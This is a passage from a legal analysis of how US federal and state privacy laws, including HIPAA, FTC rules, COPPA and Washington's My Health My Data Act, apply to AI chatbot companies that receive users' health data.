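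If Congress simply added AI providers to the list of covered entities, HIPAA would still leave gaps in protection for their users. It sets no maximum period for keeping a patient's record. It gives patients a right to get copies and request corrections, but no general right to have a record deleted. This is sensible for a hospital, since a doctor may need an old blood test to interpret a new one. But a chatbot user who regrets pasting in a report wants it gone, and OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy, despite its exceptions, gives that user a way to delete it that HIPAA would not.

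Any extension of HIPAA to chatbot companies would also have to define in its text which of their activities count as health care operations. If a company could treat improving its model as quality improvement, patients might gain security protections and breach notices but have little more control over the use of their data for training than they have now.

### The November 2026 rule

The Privacy Rule changes that HHS published in November will make it easier for patients to take records out of the system HIPAA protects. The changes take effect on January 19, 2027, but covered entities don't have to comply until July 19, and the old deadline for answering a patient's request applies until then. Hellman explains that existing business associate agreements can keep their current terms for longer, in some cases until January 18, 2028, but contractors that handle patients' requests must meet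 the new deadlines from July 2027.

The rule sets a 15-day deadline, which a hospital can extend once by up to 30 days, and provides free access through portals and personal health applications. It will also stop hospitals from demanding a notarised form or insisting on a single way of applying when an easier one is practicable. Hospitals can still require a written request, but one made through an app will count as written. Pennic reports that the rule's new definition of an electronic health record expressly includes laboratory, imaging and billing data.

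Many hospitals can already send records to patients' apps, because earlier federal rules required certified record systems to offer these connections. For their patients, the new rule will mainly speed up and secure an existing right. The change will be greater where hospitals have been slow or have charged for electronic copies.

*Department of Health and Human Services*, a review that the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress on December 3, reports that HHS believed parts of the old rule discouraged patients from getting their records and made it harder to coordinate care. HHS also saw them as an obstacle to "value-based" health care, which pays for results rather than for each service. It maintained that its changes to the rule would promote essential sharing while continuing to protect privacy. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes,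 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination.

Patients' experience gives these reasons some weight. Kristen Valdes described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease who sees specialists in several states, according to Health Data Management. Valdes blamed an incident in the daughter's care on systems that had not shared a warning about an unsuitable treatment. This is one parent's account, and Valdes also has a commercial interest because Valdes's company, b.well, supplied the medical-record connections for ChatGPT Health at its launch. Still, the problem is familiar to anyone who has carried test results between two hospitals.

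HHS's assurance about privacy is weaker, because HIPAA's protection ends when the records reach the app. HHS first proposed the changes in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was more natural then to picture an app that charted a patient's blood results than a general chatbot that might train on them.

The definition of a personal health application could therefore become important. HHS's 2021 proposal covered apps that manage information by or primarily for the individual, and excluded those that manage it primarily for someone else, such as the app's developer. Health Data Management describes a similar distinction in the final rule, between apps used primarily by or for the individual and products that act for a health care organisation. A chatbot that explains a patient's blood test fits the first description reasonably well. The word "primarily" would make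 it hard to exclude the chatbot on the ground that its company also trains on the conversation and so manages the information partly for itself.

The same AI provider can offer one product that HIPAA covers and another that it does not, so a patient may see the same logo on both.

The fee and access rules give a company that wants a steady supply of patients' records another reason to build an app for patients rather than receive the records as a third party. Access through a personal health application will be free, but a hospital may still charge for some copies that a patient directs to a third party, such as a lawyer. The right to direct copies to third parties is also narrower, since it covers only electronic copies of information in an electronic health record.

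Some of these apps will have contractual duties even if HIPAA does not cover them. Pennic's examples of personal health applications include apps that retrieve records for individuals through TEFCA, a federally backed framework for exchanging records between networks. TEFCA's contracts require such apps to obtain consent, protect the data and let people delete it. But an app can also connect directly to a hospital's record system without joining TEFCA, and the patient has a right to send the blood-test report there even if the app has made none of those promises.

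## Other US federal rules that reach chatbot companies

An AI provider that HIPAA does not cover must still obey section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. Section 5 exempts banks, airlines and most nonprofits, but it covers the companies that run the large chatbots. The FTC also enforces a rule on breaches of personal health records, which covers some chatbots but probably not others. Four older federal laws protect particular groups or kinds of record and only occasionally apply to a prompt.

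### Broken promises and unavoidable harm

To prove deception under section 5, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent or injury. If an AI provider promises not to train on a patient's blood-test report and trains on it anyway, the FTC can bring a case on the broken promise alone.

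Claims about HIPAA can be deceptive too. Anthropic describes Claude for Healthcare as "built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure", as CyberScoop noted. That may be accurate for a hospital with the right contract, but it would mislead a patient who thought it applied to a personal account. The FTC accused GoodRx of misrepresenting its HIPAA compliance, among other charges, according to *A Health Privacy ‘Check-Up’* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025).

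A practice can be unfair even if it breaks no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. The agency has reason to use this power carefully. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

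The ban on deception does little to protect users when a company makes few promises about their data. Elon Musk invited X users to submit X-rays and MRI scans to the Grok chatbot for analysis. Geoghegan and Winters found that X's privacy policy ruled out selling personal information but allowed the company to share it with unnamed trusted third parties. X could probably have shared a scan with one of them without breaking its promises.

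A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less, as OpenAI did in November when it narrowed its commitments on training and advertising. But in past cases the FTC has treated it as unfair for a company to apply a major privacy policy change to data it already holds without asking users. In 2023 the genetic-testing company 1Health agreed to pay $75,000 after the FTC alleged, among other things, that it had retroactively widened its data-sharing policy. The FTC could make a similar argument if OpenAI applied its November terms to conversations that patients had under the July promise. For later conversations, the FTC could enforce only the weaker promise.

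It is even harder for the FTC to challenge a company for keeping data when no one is visibly harmed, because an unfairness case requires an actual or likely injury. In January 2024 the agency still charged InMarket, which collected phone locations for advertising, with unfairly keeping them for five years. Weeks later it made a similar charge against Blackbaud, a software company that had kept former customers' data for years before a hacker stole it.

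The FTC has since become more cautious. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that the FTC objected to the original case because it relied largely on the possibility of misuse. With this view, the FTC is unlikely to sue a company just for storing a user's blood-test report for five years.

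### Whether a chatbot is a "personal health record"

In 2009 Congress told the FTC to write a breach rule for online health records outside HIPAA. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) is the amended version, in force since July 29, 2024. A company comes under it mainly by offering a personal health record, which has three elements:

- It is an electronic record of identifiable health information about an individual.
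- It has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources.
- It is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual.

A health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must also have created or received the health information. This would seem to exclude most of what people type into apps, so the FTC defined "covered health care provider", for this rule only, to include online services that let people track symptoms, diagnoses, tests, diet or sleep, or that provide other health-related tools. The maker of such an app then counts as the provider that receives the information.

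The FTC illustrated the definition of a personal health record with hypothetical health-advice sites. A site that only publishes information about illnesses is not a personal health record. A site where users log in, enter symptoms and get possible diagnoses does hold a record, but the rule doesn't cover it if the user is its only source of information. The rule would cover the site if it also drew location data from the user's phone, because the second source need not contain health information.

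ChatGPT with connected medical records appears to meet all three parts of the definition. It holds identifiable test results, draws them from hospitals and wellness apps, and does this for the patient. The rule also covers companies that send identifiable health information to a personal health record or handle such information for its vendor, so it would probably cover b.well, which supplied the connection at launch.

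It is less clear whether a general chatbot counts as a personal health record. It can easily meet the requirement for multiple sources, since the FTC counts a link to a phone's calendar and features that few people use. But the FTC said a product must relate "more than tangentially to health". A general retailer's app can record that someone bought a pregnancy test without becoming a personal health record, unless the retailer adds features that it promotes for health.

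A chatbot sold for coding and office work resembles the retailer's ordinary app. ChatGPT resembles it less because OpenAI promotes its health features and no longer keeps connected records only in a separate space. None of the FTC's examples is a general chatbot, so a court could reasonably decide either way. A patient who links a hospital account therefore has a good claim to this rule's protection, but the claim is doubtful if the patient instead pastes the same blood test into a chatbot without that feature.

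### When sharing counts as a breach

Under the rule, a breach occurs when someone acquires unsecured health information without the individual's authorisation, so a company can commit a breach by deliberately sharing users' data without their agreement. The FTC treats sharing as authorised only if it fits the company's disclosures and users' reasonable expectations and users have a meaningful choice, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy is not enough.

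An app built on another company's model can still send the blood-test report to that model to get an answer. To follow the FTC's example of an authorised disclosure, the app would need to explain this sharing clearly, and its contract would need to bar the model's owner from using the report for anything else. If the contract let the owner train its own models on the report, the app would need a stronger argument that the patient had agreed to the sharing.

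A company may also commit a breach if it collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another without the person's authorisation. Secretly training on connected records could qualify. The case for a breach is much weaker if the company discloses the training and lets users turn it off, even if few users find the setting.

After a breach, the company must notify each affected person without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must notify the FTC at the same time, and the media too if at least 500 of them live in one state. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. Properly encrypted data is exempt, but the exemption should not apply when a thief logs in with a patient's stolen password, because the thief sees readable text.

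The rule requires only notification after a breach. Some commenters asked the FTC to also limit retention or ban the sale of health data. The agency replied that companies should limit retention and offer deletion, but it did not require either. An AI provider can therefore keep the report for a decade and still comply with the rule, provided no breach occurs.

Business groups argued that Congress had meant to cover a narrow kind of record and that the FTC was exceeding its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) said the agency was turning a breach rule into privacy restrictions on "virtually all health and wellness apps". The FTC answered that its definitions followed the statute closely and that companies could avoid the cost of notices by preventing breaches. The FTC's reading is defensible, though calling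 a diet app a health care provider is a stretch.

In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had first applied the rule to most health apps. *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026) reports a unanimous vote by commissioners who were all Republican appointees. The 2024 rule remains in force, so the duty to notify customers still exists, despite what the article's title suggests. One reason the FTC gave for the withdrawal, in its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, was that the 2024 rule had superseded the statement. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency at the time of the withdrawal, had voted against the 2024 amendments, so the agency seems unlikely to enforce the rule vigorously where it is unclear whether the definition applies.

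### The health-data cases

The FTC did not enforce the breach rule at all until 2023. Its main health-data settlements, including some under section 5 alone, are these.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo Health, period tracker (2021) | Shared data on users' periods and pregnancies with Facebook, Google and others despite promising privacy | None | Consent before sharing; an outside privacy review |
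| GoodRx, prescription discounts (2023) | Shared users' medicines and health conditions with advertising platforms between 2017 and 2020, and sent no breach notices | $1.5 million penalty | No sharing of health data for advertising; limits on retention |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | Gave email addresses and health-questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies | $7.8 million for refunds | No sharing of health data for advertising; a retention schedule |
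| Premom, ovulation tracker (2023) | Shared health data with Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer, and sent no breach notices | $100,000 penalty, plus $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| Cerebral, online mental health care (2024) | Passed data on nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, and mailed postcards that revealed patients' treatment | $5.1 million for refunds and $2 million of a $10 million penalty | No use of health data for most advertising; deletion of most data not needed for care, unless patients consent to its retention |

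Flo paid nothing partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek a penalty when a company breaks a specific rule, and GoodRx and Premom paid penalties under the breach rule. Whether an AI provider is fined for a first broken promise about medical data could therefore depend on whether its chatbot is a personal health record.

All five cases involved companies that promised privacy and then sent data to advertising or analytics firms. The FTC did not pursue any of them simply for keeping health data. The settlements limited retention, but only after the FTC had found other conduct to object to.

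A current lawsuit follows the same pattern. In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it shared customers' health information with advertising platforms despite its privacy promises (MediaPost, *FTC Charges Hims And Hers With Duping Consumers Over Privacy, Billing*, 2026). The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, 2026). The FTC (2026) announced in November that five more states had joined the suit.

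### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept the photos indefinitely. It also used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

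In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept it too long. The settlement required it to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC could seek a similar order against an AI provider that trained on blood-test reports after promising not to. The order would take away what the company gained from that training, which it would keep if it deleted only the stored text. But the earlier orders covered fairly specialised models, and destroying a general chatbot over a small fraction of its training data would be far more drastic. The FTC would more likely accept a promise about future models, or seek deletion of a version fine-tuned on the disputed data.

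### Chatbot companies under inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions for a study of chatbots that act as companions. The study focused on children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies use or share personal information from users' conversations. The FTC can legally compel answers in such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

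Character Technologies has since gone bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general asked the court in October 2026 to protect users in any sale. The company holds private conversations about mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Federal bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy had ruled out transferring it, so this protection again depends on what the company promised users.

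The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the subpoenas followed safety incidents. Stored prompts therefore do not seem to be the main subject. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and requested marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC may never bring charges.

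A case about a broken privacy promise would fit the FTC's current approach better than one about what a chatbot can do. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* finds that the agency has largely stopped suing AI companies over their products' capabilities. But it acted against the dating service OkCupid and Match Group Americas for misleading users about sharing their data with an outside company, in this case an AI firm. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* calls this a classic deception case and a sign of retreat from the broader unfairness claims of earlier years.

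### Children, banks, schools and stored messages

Four other federal laws could apply to prompts. The last two columns assume that an adult pastes the text into an ordinary consumer chatbot.

| Law | Whom it binds | Blood-test report | Social Security number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Online services that collect data from children under 13 | No | No |
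| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Financial institutions and, in part, those that receive their customers' data | No | No |
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Schools that receive federal education funds | No | No |
| Stored Communications Act | Public services that carry, store or process communications | Possibly | Possibly |

COPPA requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects a child's personal information. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply. The amended rule forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written policy that states when they will delete it. A service also needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so it requires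 separate consent.

COPPA deals more directly with retention and training than any other federal rule, but it has a large gap. It applies only if a service is directed to children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A general chatbot company whose terms exclude younger children may have no COPPA duties to an 11-year-old who lies about their age. The law also covers only information collected from a child, so it does not protect a child's blood test that a parent uploads.

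The FTC is at least willing to enforce this law. It reached a $10 million COPPA settlement with Disney in 2025, and an official said children's privacy would remain a large part of its work (Coyer, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026). The agency also wants companies to check users' ages, and in February 2026 it said it would not bring COPPA cases against services that collect data solely to do so, if they meet certain conditions (Retail Consumer Products Law, *FTC Updates*, 2026). Better age checks would make it harder for companies to claim they did not know a user was a child.

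The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to secure customers' information, explain how they share it and let customers refuse some sharing. A bank that uses an AI provider for its chatbot must oversee how the provider protects a Social Security number that a customer types into it. The act doesn't protect the same number typed into a personal ChatGPT account, even if the user is asking about a mortgage. An AI provider could itself become a financial institution under the act, for example by preparing tax returns.

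FERPA covers records that a school, or a company acting for it, keeps about a student. A university can give these records to an AI provider without the student's consent if the provider does work the university would otherwise do itself, stays under the university's direct control and uses the records only for that work. FERPA does not protect students who paste their own transcripts into personal accounts. It can also cover health records, because HIPAA excludes many records from campus clinics that treat students. The US Department of Education enforces FERPA mainly by threatening to withhold funds from schools, and students cannot sue under it.

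The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids covered services to disclose the contents of users' communications without consent, unless an exception applies, such as a warrant. The rule applies whatever the text is about, so it could protect a blood-test report and a Social Security number equally. Courts have generally refused to let private litigants subpoena such contents from the provider. If the act covers chatbots, someone who wants their spouse's chats for a divorce case would usually have to demand them from the spouse rather than from OpenAI. People can sue over knowing or intentional violations, with minimum damages of $1,000.

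Congress wrote the act for email and rented computing, and chatbots fit its categories awkwardly. A chatbot looks more like a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public, than like email, because the user isn't writing to another person. But the act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider keeps them solely to provide storage or processing to the customer and has no authority to access them for other services. An AI provider whose terms let it train on prompts or use them for advertising may fail that condition. The act also restricts only disclosure to others, so it would not stop the provider from keeping the blood-test report or training on it.

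## State health-privacy and consumer-privacy laws

Outside HIPAA, federal law does little to stop an AI provider from keeping an adult's blood-test report or training a model on it. Some states have stricter laws, the most important of which is Washington's My Health My Data Act. Most of the act took effect on March 31, 2024. It limits what a company may do with health data, gives people a right to have their data deleted, and lets them sue.

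### What Washington's act covers

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects "consumer health data", which it defines as personal information that is reasonably linkable to a consumer and identifies the consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health status. Its examples include diagnostic testing, medication and symptoms, so the blood-test report clearly qualifies.

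Consumer health data also includes inferences. If a chatbot's memory feature concludes from someone's requests for recipes that the person has diabetes, the stored note is consumer health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. The definition has limits. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, explains that a record that someone bought toilet paper is not health data, but an app that tracks a person's digestion does collect it.

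Because the definition depends on the information, not the product, the act also protects a diagnosis that someone mentions while asking for help with a work email. It does not protect a Social Security number typed into a question about taxes. The act exempts PHI, but that exemption covers only the hospital's copy of the blood-test report, not the copy that the patient pastes into a consumer chatbot.

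The act applies to any legal entity that decides why and how to process the data and either does business in Washington or aims its products at consumers there. Small companies are not exempt, but they get three extra months to comply (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). If an app sends prompts to another company's model, the app's maker is the regulated entity, and the model's owner can be its "processor", which must follow the instructions in their contract. A processor that goes beyond those instructions, for example by training on the prompts for its own purposes, takes on all the duties of a regulated entity.

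Washington's My Health My Data Act covers state residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington. "Collect" includes accessing, retaining and otherwise processing data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) warned that this could extend the law to people elsewhere whose data merely passes through the state.

### Which uses are "necessary"

A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the person has requested. Collecting includes keeping and processing, so a company that has lawfully received a blood-test report still needs one of these justifications to keep the report and for each further use of it.

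Processing the report to explain the results is clearly necessary. Saving the chat so that the patient can return to it is probably necessary too, at least if the patient chose an ordinary chat over a temporary one. Long retention is harder to defend. If Anthropic can serve users who opt out of training while storing their chats for only 30 days, it can hardly need five years to serve everyone else.

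Training is the most contested use. The patient asked for an explanation of one blood test, and the model can give it without training on the report. An AI provider could argue that people are asking for a good chatbot, which the company can maintain only by learning from how people use it. But users who opt out of training still get the service, which suggests that the company doesn't need to train on their data to provide it.

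If training is not necessary, the company needs consent. Under the act, consent must be opt-in and a "clear affirmative act", and a company cannot get it through general terms of use or deceptive design. A training setting that is on by default, and that the patient has never opened, does not meet this standard. On a plain reading, training by default on Washington users' health data breaks the law unless the company properly de-identifies the data first. Companies may read "necessary" more broadly, and judges have had few chances to correct them.

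Under the act, sharing health data with another company requires separate consent, unless the sharing is necessary for the requested service. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. The act also limits which employees and contractors may see the data, which makes it hard to justify showing a medical chat to human reviewers for product improvement.

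The necessity test covers only a service requested by the person "to whom such consumer health data relates". If the patient mentions a mother's diabetes, the mother has neither requested the service nor consented to the processing. Read literally, the act could forbid the chatbot company to process that sentence, even to answer a question about inherited risk. A court would probably look for a way around this, but there is no obvious one in the wording.

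### Deletion and lawsuits

When a user asks for deletion, the company has 45 days to remove the data from every part of its network, and it can extend that deadline once by another 45 days. It has up to six months to delete the data from backups. It must also tell everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete their copies.

OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period is shorter than the act's deadline, but the act restricts leftover copies more tightly. A company cannot keep a chat merely because it has detached the text from the user's account. De-identified data is exempt only if no one could reasonably link it to the person, so a blood-test report with a name on it is still covered. A company can process data to prevent fraud, security incidents or illegal activity, which might justify keeping a prompt that its abuse classifiers flagged, but it must prove that the exception applies.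 The act does not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether a deletion request covers a model already trained on the report.

Any breach of the act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general and individuals can both sue, and individuals may recover legal fees and up to three times their actual damages, according to Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025). However, individuals must show an injury to their business or property. A patient who is upset that their report was used to train a model may have no such injury.

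Critics of Washington's My Health My Data Act had predicted many lawsuits. The first, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, came in February 2025, when a user sued over Amazon software that other companies build into their apps. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) describes claims under the act and federal wiretap law. The complaint is about location data that might reveal visits to health services, so the case is a poor test of how the act applies to chats with AI.

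In *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*, Bracy (2026) reported in October that fears of mass litigation under the state's My Health My Data Act had proved unwarranted and that there had been little public enforcement. Attorney General Nick Brown said that the law was still fairly new and that his office preferred to resolve problems without going to court. That may be sensible, but it means nobody outside the office can tell whether AI providers comply. Washington's legislature has ordered a review of enforcement under the act (Counsel Stack, *Review of enforcement actions under the Washington my health my data act*, 2026).

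The bankruptcy of Character Technologies exposes another gap. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company planned to auction its assets, including the chats of 2.1 million minors, on December 1, 2026. The only bidder it had disclosed was formed a day before the company chose it. By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

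Many of the chats that AI providers store must contain health data. Washington's My Health My Data Act doesn't count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes control of the assets and complies with the act, so a bankrupt AI provider would not need a signed authorisation from each Washington user to transfer their chats. The buyer would inherit the duties on consent and deletion, but users would have to find out who holds their conversations before they could ask for them to be deleted.

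### How other states' laws compare

| Law | Trigger | Consent | Deletion | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Data that identifies a person's health status | Needed for anything not necessary to the requested service; separate consent to share | Yes, including backups | Attorney general; individuals |
| Nevada, SB 370 | Data a company uses to identify a person's health status | Much as in Washington | Yes | Attorney general |
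| California, Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Medical information held by health care providers and by companies whose software is designed to maintain it | Needed for most disclosures, and for uses not necessary to the patient's care | No general right | Public prosecutors; individuals |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Personal data held by larger businesses | Not needed to collect adults' data; users can limit some uses of sensitive data | Yes, with exceptions | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals only after certain breaches |
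| Typical general state law | Personal data held by businesses above a size threshold | Needed for sensitive data, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Attorney general |
| New York, Health Information Privacy Act (not yet law) | Data processed in connection with a person's health status | Needed unless the use is strictly necessary; no sale even with consent | Yes, within 30 days | Attorney general |

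Nevada's law, in force since March 2024, resembles Washington's but covers data only if the company uses it to identify a person's health status. An AI provider could argue that it only stores a patient's blood-test report and does not use it that way. That argument is weak if the chatbot has explained the patient's high blood sugar, and weaker still if it has saved a memory of it.

California has extended its medical confidentiality act, which is older than HIPAA, to some software. The act treats a business as a health care provider if it offers software designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage it. ChatGPT's feature for connected records seems to fit this description, but an ordinary chatbot probably does not, even if someone pastes a medical report into it. Companies covered by the act need a patient's authorisation to use medical information for anything unnecessary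 to the patient's care, which seems to include training a general model. If a company negligently releases their information, patients can each claim $1,000 without proving any loss.

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers more data than Washington's law but places weaker requirements on companies. It covers the whole blood-test report and a Social Security number typed on its own, which it classes as sensitive. Companies may not keep personal data longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Users can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive data to what an average person would expect from the service, but only if the company collects the data to infer things about them. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. This gives Californians a stronger argument than Washingtonians have for demanding deletion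 from a model, though the deletion is no easier to carry out.

About 20 states, including California, had general privacy laws in force by January 2026. WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) noted that Washington, whose proposals other states have copied, still has none. Most of these laws require opt-in consent for sensitive data, but they often define health data narrowly. Virginia's law covers information that reveals a diagnosis, so it may not cover a normal cholesterol reading.

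Virginia's law, like many modelled on it, also lets companies use data for internal research to develop or improve their products. An AI provider could defend much of its training under that exception, which Washington's act lacks. Maryland's law, by contrast, allows companies to collect sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product the person has requested, and bans its sale outright. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required covered companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

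### Wiretap claims and state enforcement

Lawyers suing over chats have often turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which forbids outsiders to intercept a communication without the consent of everyone involved. The act allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss, which makes class actions attractive.

Eavesdropping claims against AI providers are difficult because the provider is usually a party to the conversation, and a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. A patient who types into ChatGPT, for example, is communicating with OpenAI's own service. The claim works better when someone contacts one business and another company's AI processes the exchange. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to Verizon and other companies objected to Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. In February 2025 a federal judge refused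 to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Other judges in California have required evidence that the vendor actually did so.

The same reasoning could apply when a patient enters blood test results into a clinic's website and a separate AI provider generates the reply. A contract that bars the provider from training on the text would then help both the provider and the patient. Such a contract would not help someone who objects to what OpenAI keeps from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

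Wiretap claims have had more success against advertising trackers. In August 2025 a federal jury found Meta liable under the California act for recording what women entered into the Flo period-tracking app. Google had agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to settle the case, though Flo had paid nothing in its settlement with the FTC. In June 2026 another federal judge in California let claims proceed against an online pharmacy that had put Facebook's tracking code on its website and app (Mealey's, *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims*, 2026). A chatbot company that put such trackers on the pages where people type would risk a similar suit.

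State officials have also used the newer laws. In July 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general accused it of giving advertisers article titles that suggested readers' diagnoses. California argued that readers would not have expected this use of their data. The state could make the same argument against an AI provider that used medical chats for advertising, and perhaps against one that trained on them, though no settlement has extended the argument that far.

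### Chatbot laws that govern stored conversations

Most of the new state chatbot laws regulate what the chatbot says, such as whether it discloses that it is a machine or how it responds to talk of suicide. Of the chatbot laws that California, Maine, New York and Utah passed in 2025, only Utah's limits what companies may do with stored conversations.

Utah's law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. It bans the company from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or anything they type, with a few exceptions. If the company passes the text to a contractor that it needs to run the chatbot, both must follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if they were a covered entity and its business associate. Utah has therefore already applied HIPAA's rules to AI providers outside the health system, but only for therapy-like chatbots and only when they share text with these contractors.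 The law does not limit how long the company keeps the conversations, and it probably does not cover a general chatbot that explains a blood test.

More such laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and tracks separately whether they restrict training, advertising, and data collection or sharing. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber would restrict training and data collection and let individuals sue.

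### New York's vetoed bill and its successor

New York's legislature passed a Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025 that was stricter than Washington's in several ways, but Governor Hochul vetoed it. Companies would have needed a person's authorisation for any use of health information that was not strictly necessary for a listed purpose. They would have had to wait at least 24 hours before requesting that authorisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). They would also have had to publish a data retention schedule. Ballard Spahr's *New York Governor Vetoes NY Health Privacy Act* says the bill covered employees' data and data de-identified to HIPAA's standard. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 20% of a company's revenue from New York consumers.

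Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the New York Health Information Privacy Act on December 19, 2025. In her veto memo, she called the bill well-intentioned but so broad that it created "potentially significant uncertainty about the information subject to regulation" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*). More than 50 organisations had asked for a veto, according to Heather Mulligan of the state's Business Council (Mulligan (2025), *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act*). The bill's sponsors, Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal, accused Hochul of siding with "Big Tech" (Krueger and Rosenthal (2025), *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*). The complaint about uncertainty has some force for a general chatbot, since a question about sleep or diet may or may not reveal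 an illness.

The sponsors filed a revised version in February 2026. Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026) explains that it drops the 24-hour wait and the revenue-based penalty, leaving a maximum of $15,000 per violation, and adds exemptions. The telehealth group ATA Action (2026) still had concerns in May. The Senate passed the bill on June 3, and the Assembly also approved it. Hochul had still not signed it in early December, according to *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, a campaign page from the civil-liberties group NYCLU. The legislature has until the end of the year to send it to her.

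If Hochul signs the New York State Senate's *New York Health Information Privacy Act* (2026), the patient would gain several protections that Washington does not offer. The bill would bar companies from selling health information, even with consent, and require them to dispose of it within 60 days after they no longer need it for the purpose they disclosed. Closing an account would count as a request for deletion.

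However, the new bill is less clear than the old one about training. Its list of strictly necessary purposes now includes "developing, improving, or repairing" a product the person has requested. An AI provider would argue that training on the blood-test report improves the chatbot the patient asked to use. But a single report is hardly ever strictly necessary to a model that learns from millions of conversations. The bill also excludes research and development from the "internal business operations" it permits, and exempts research data only if the company de-identifies it and an ethics board approves. The better reading is therefore that training would still need authorisation.

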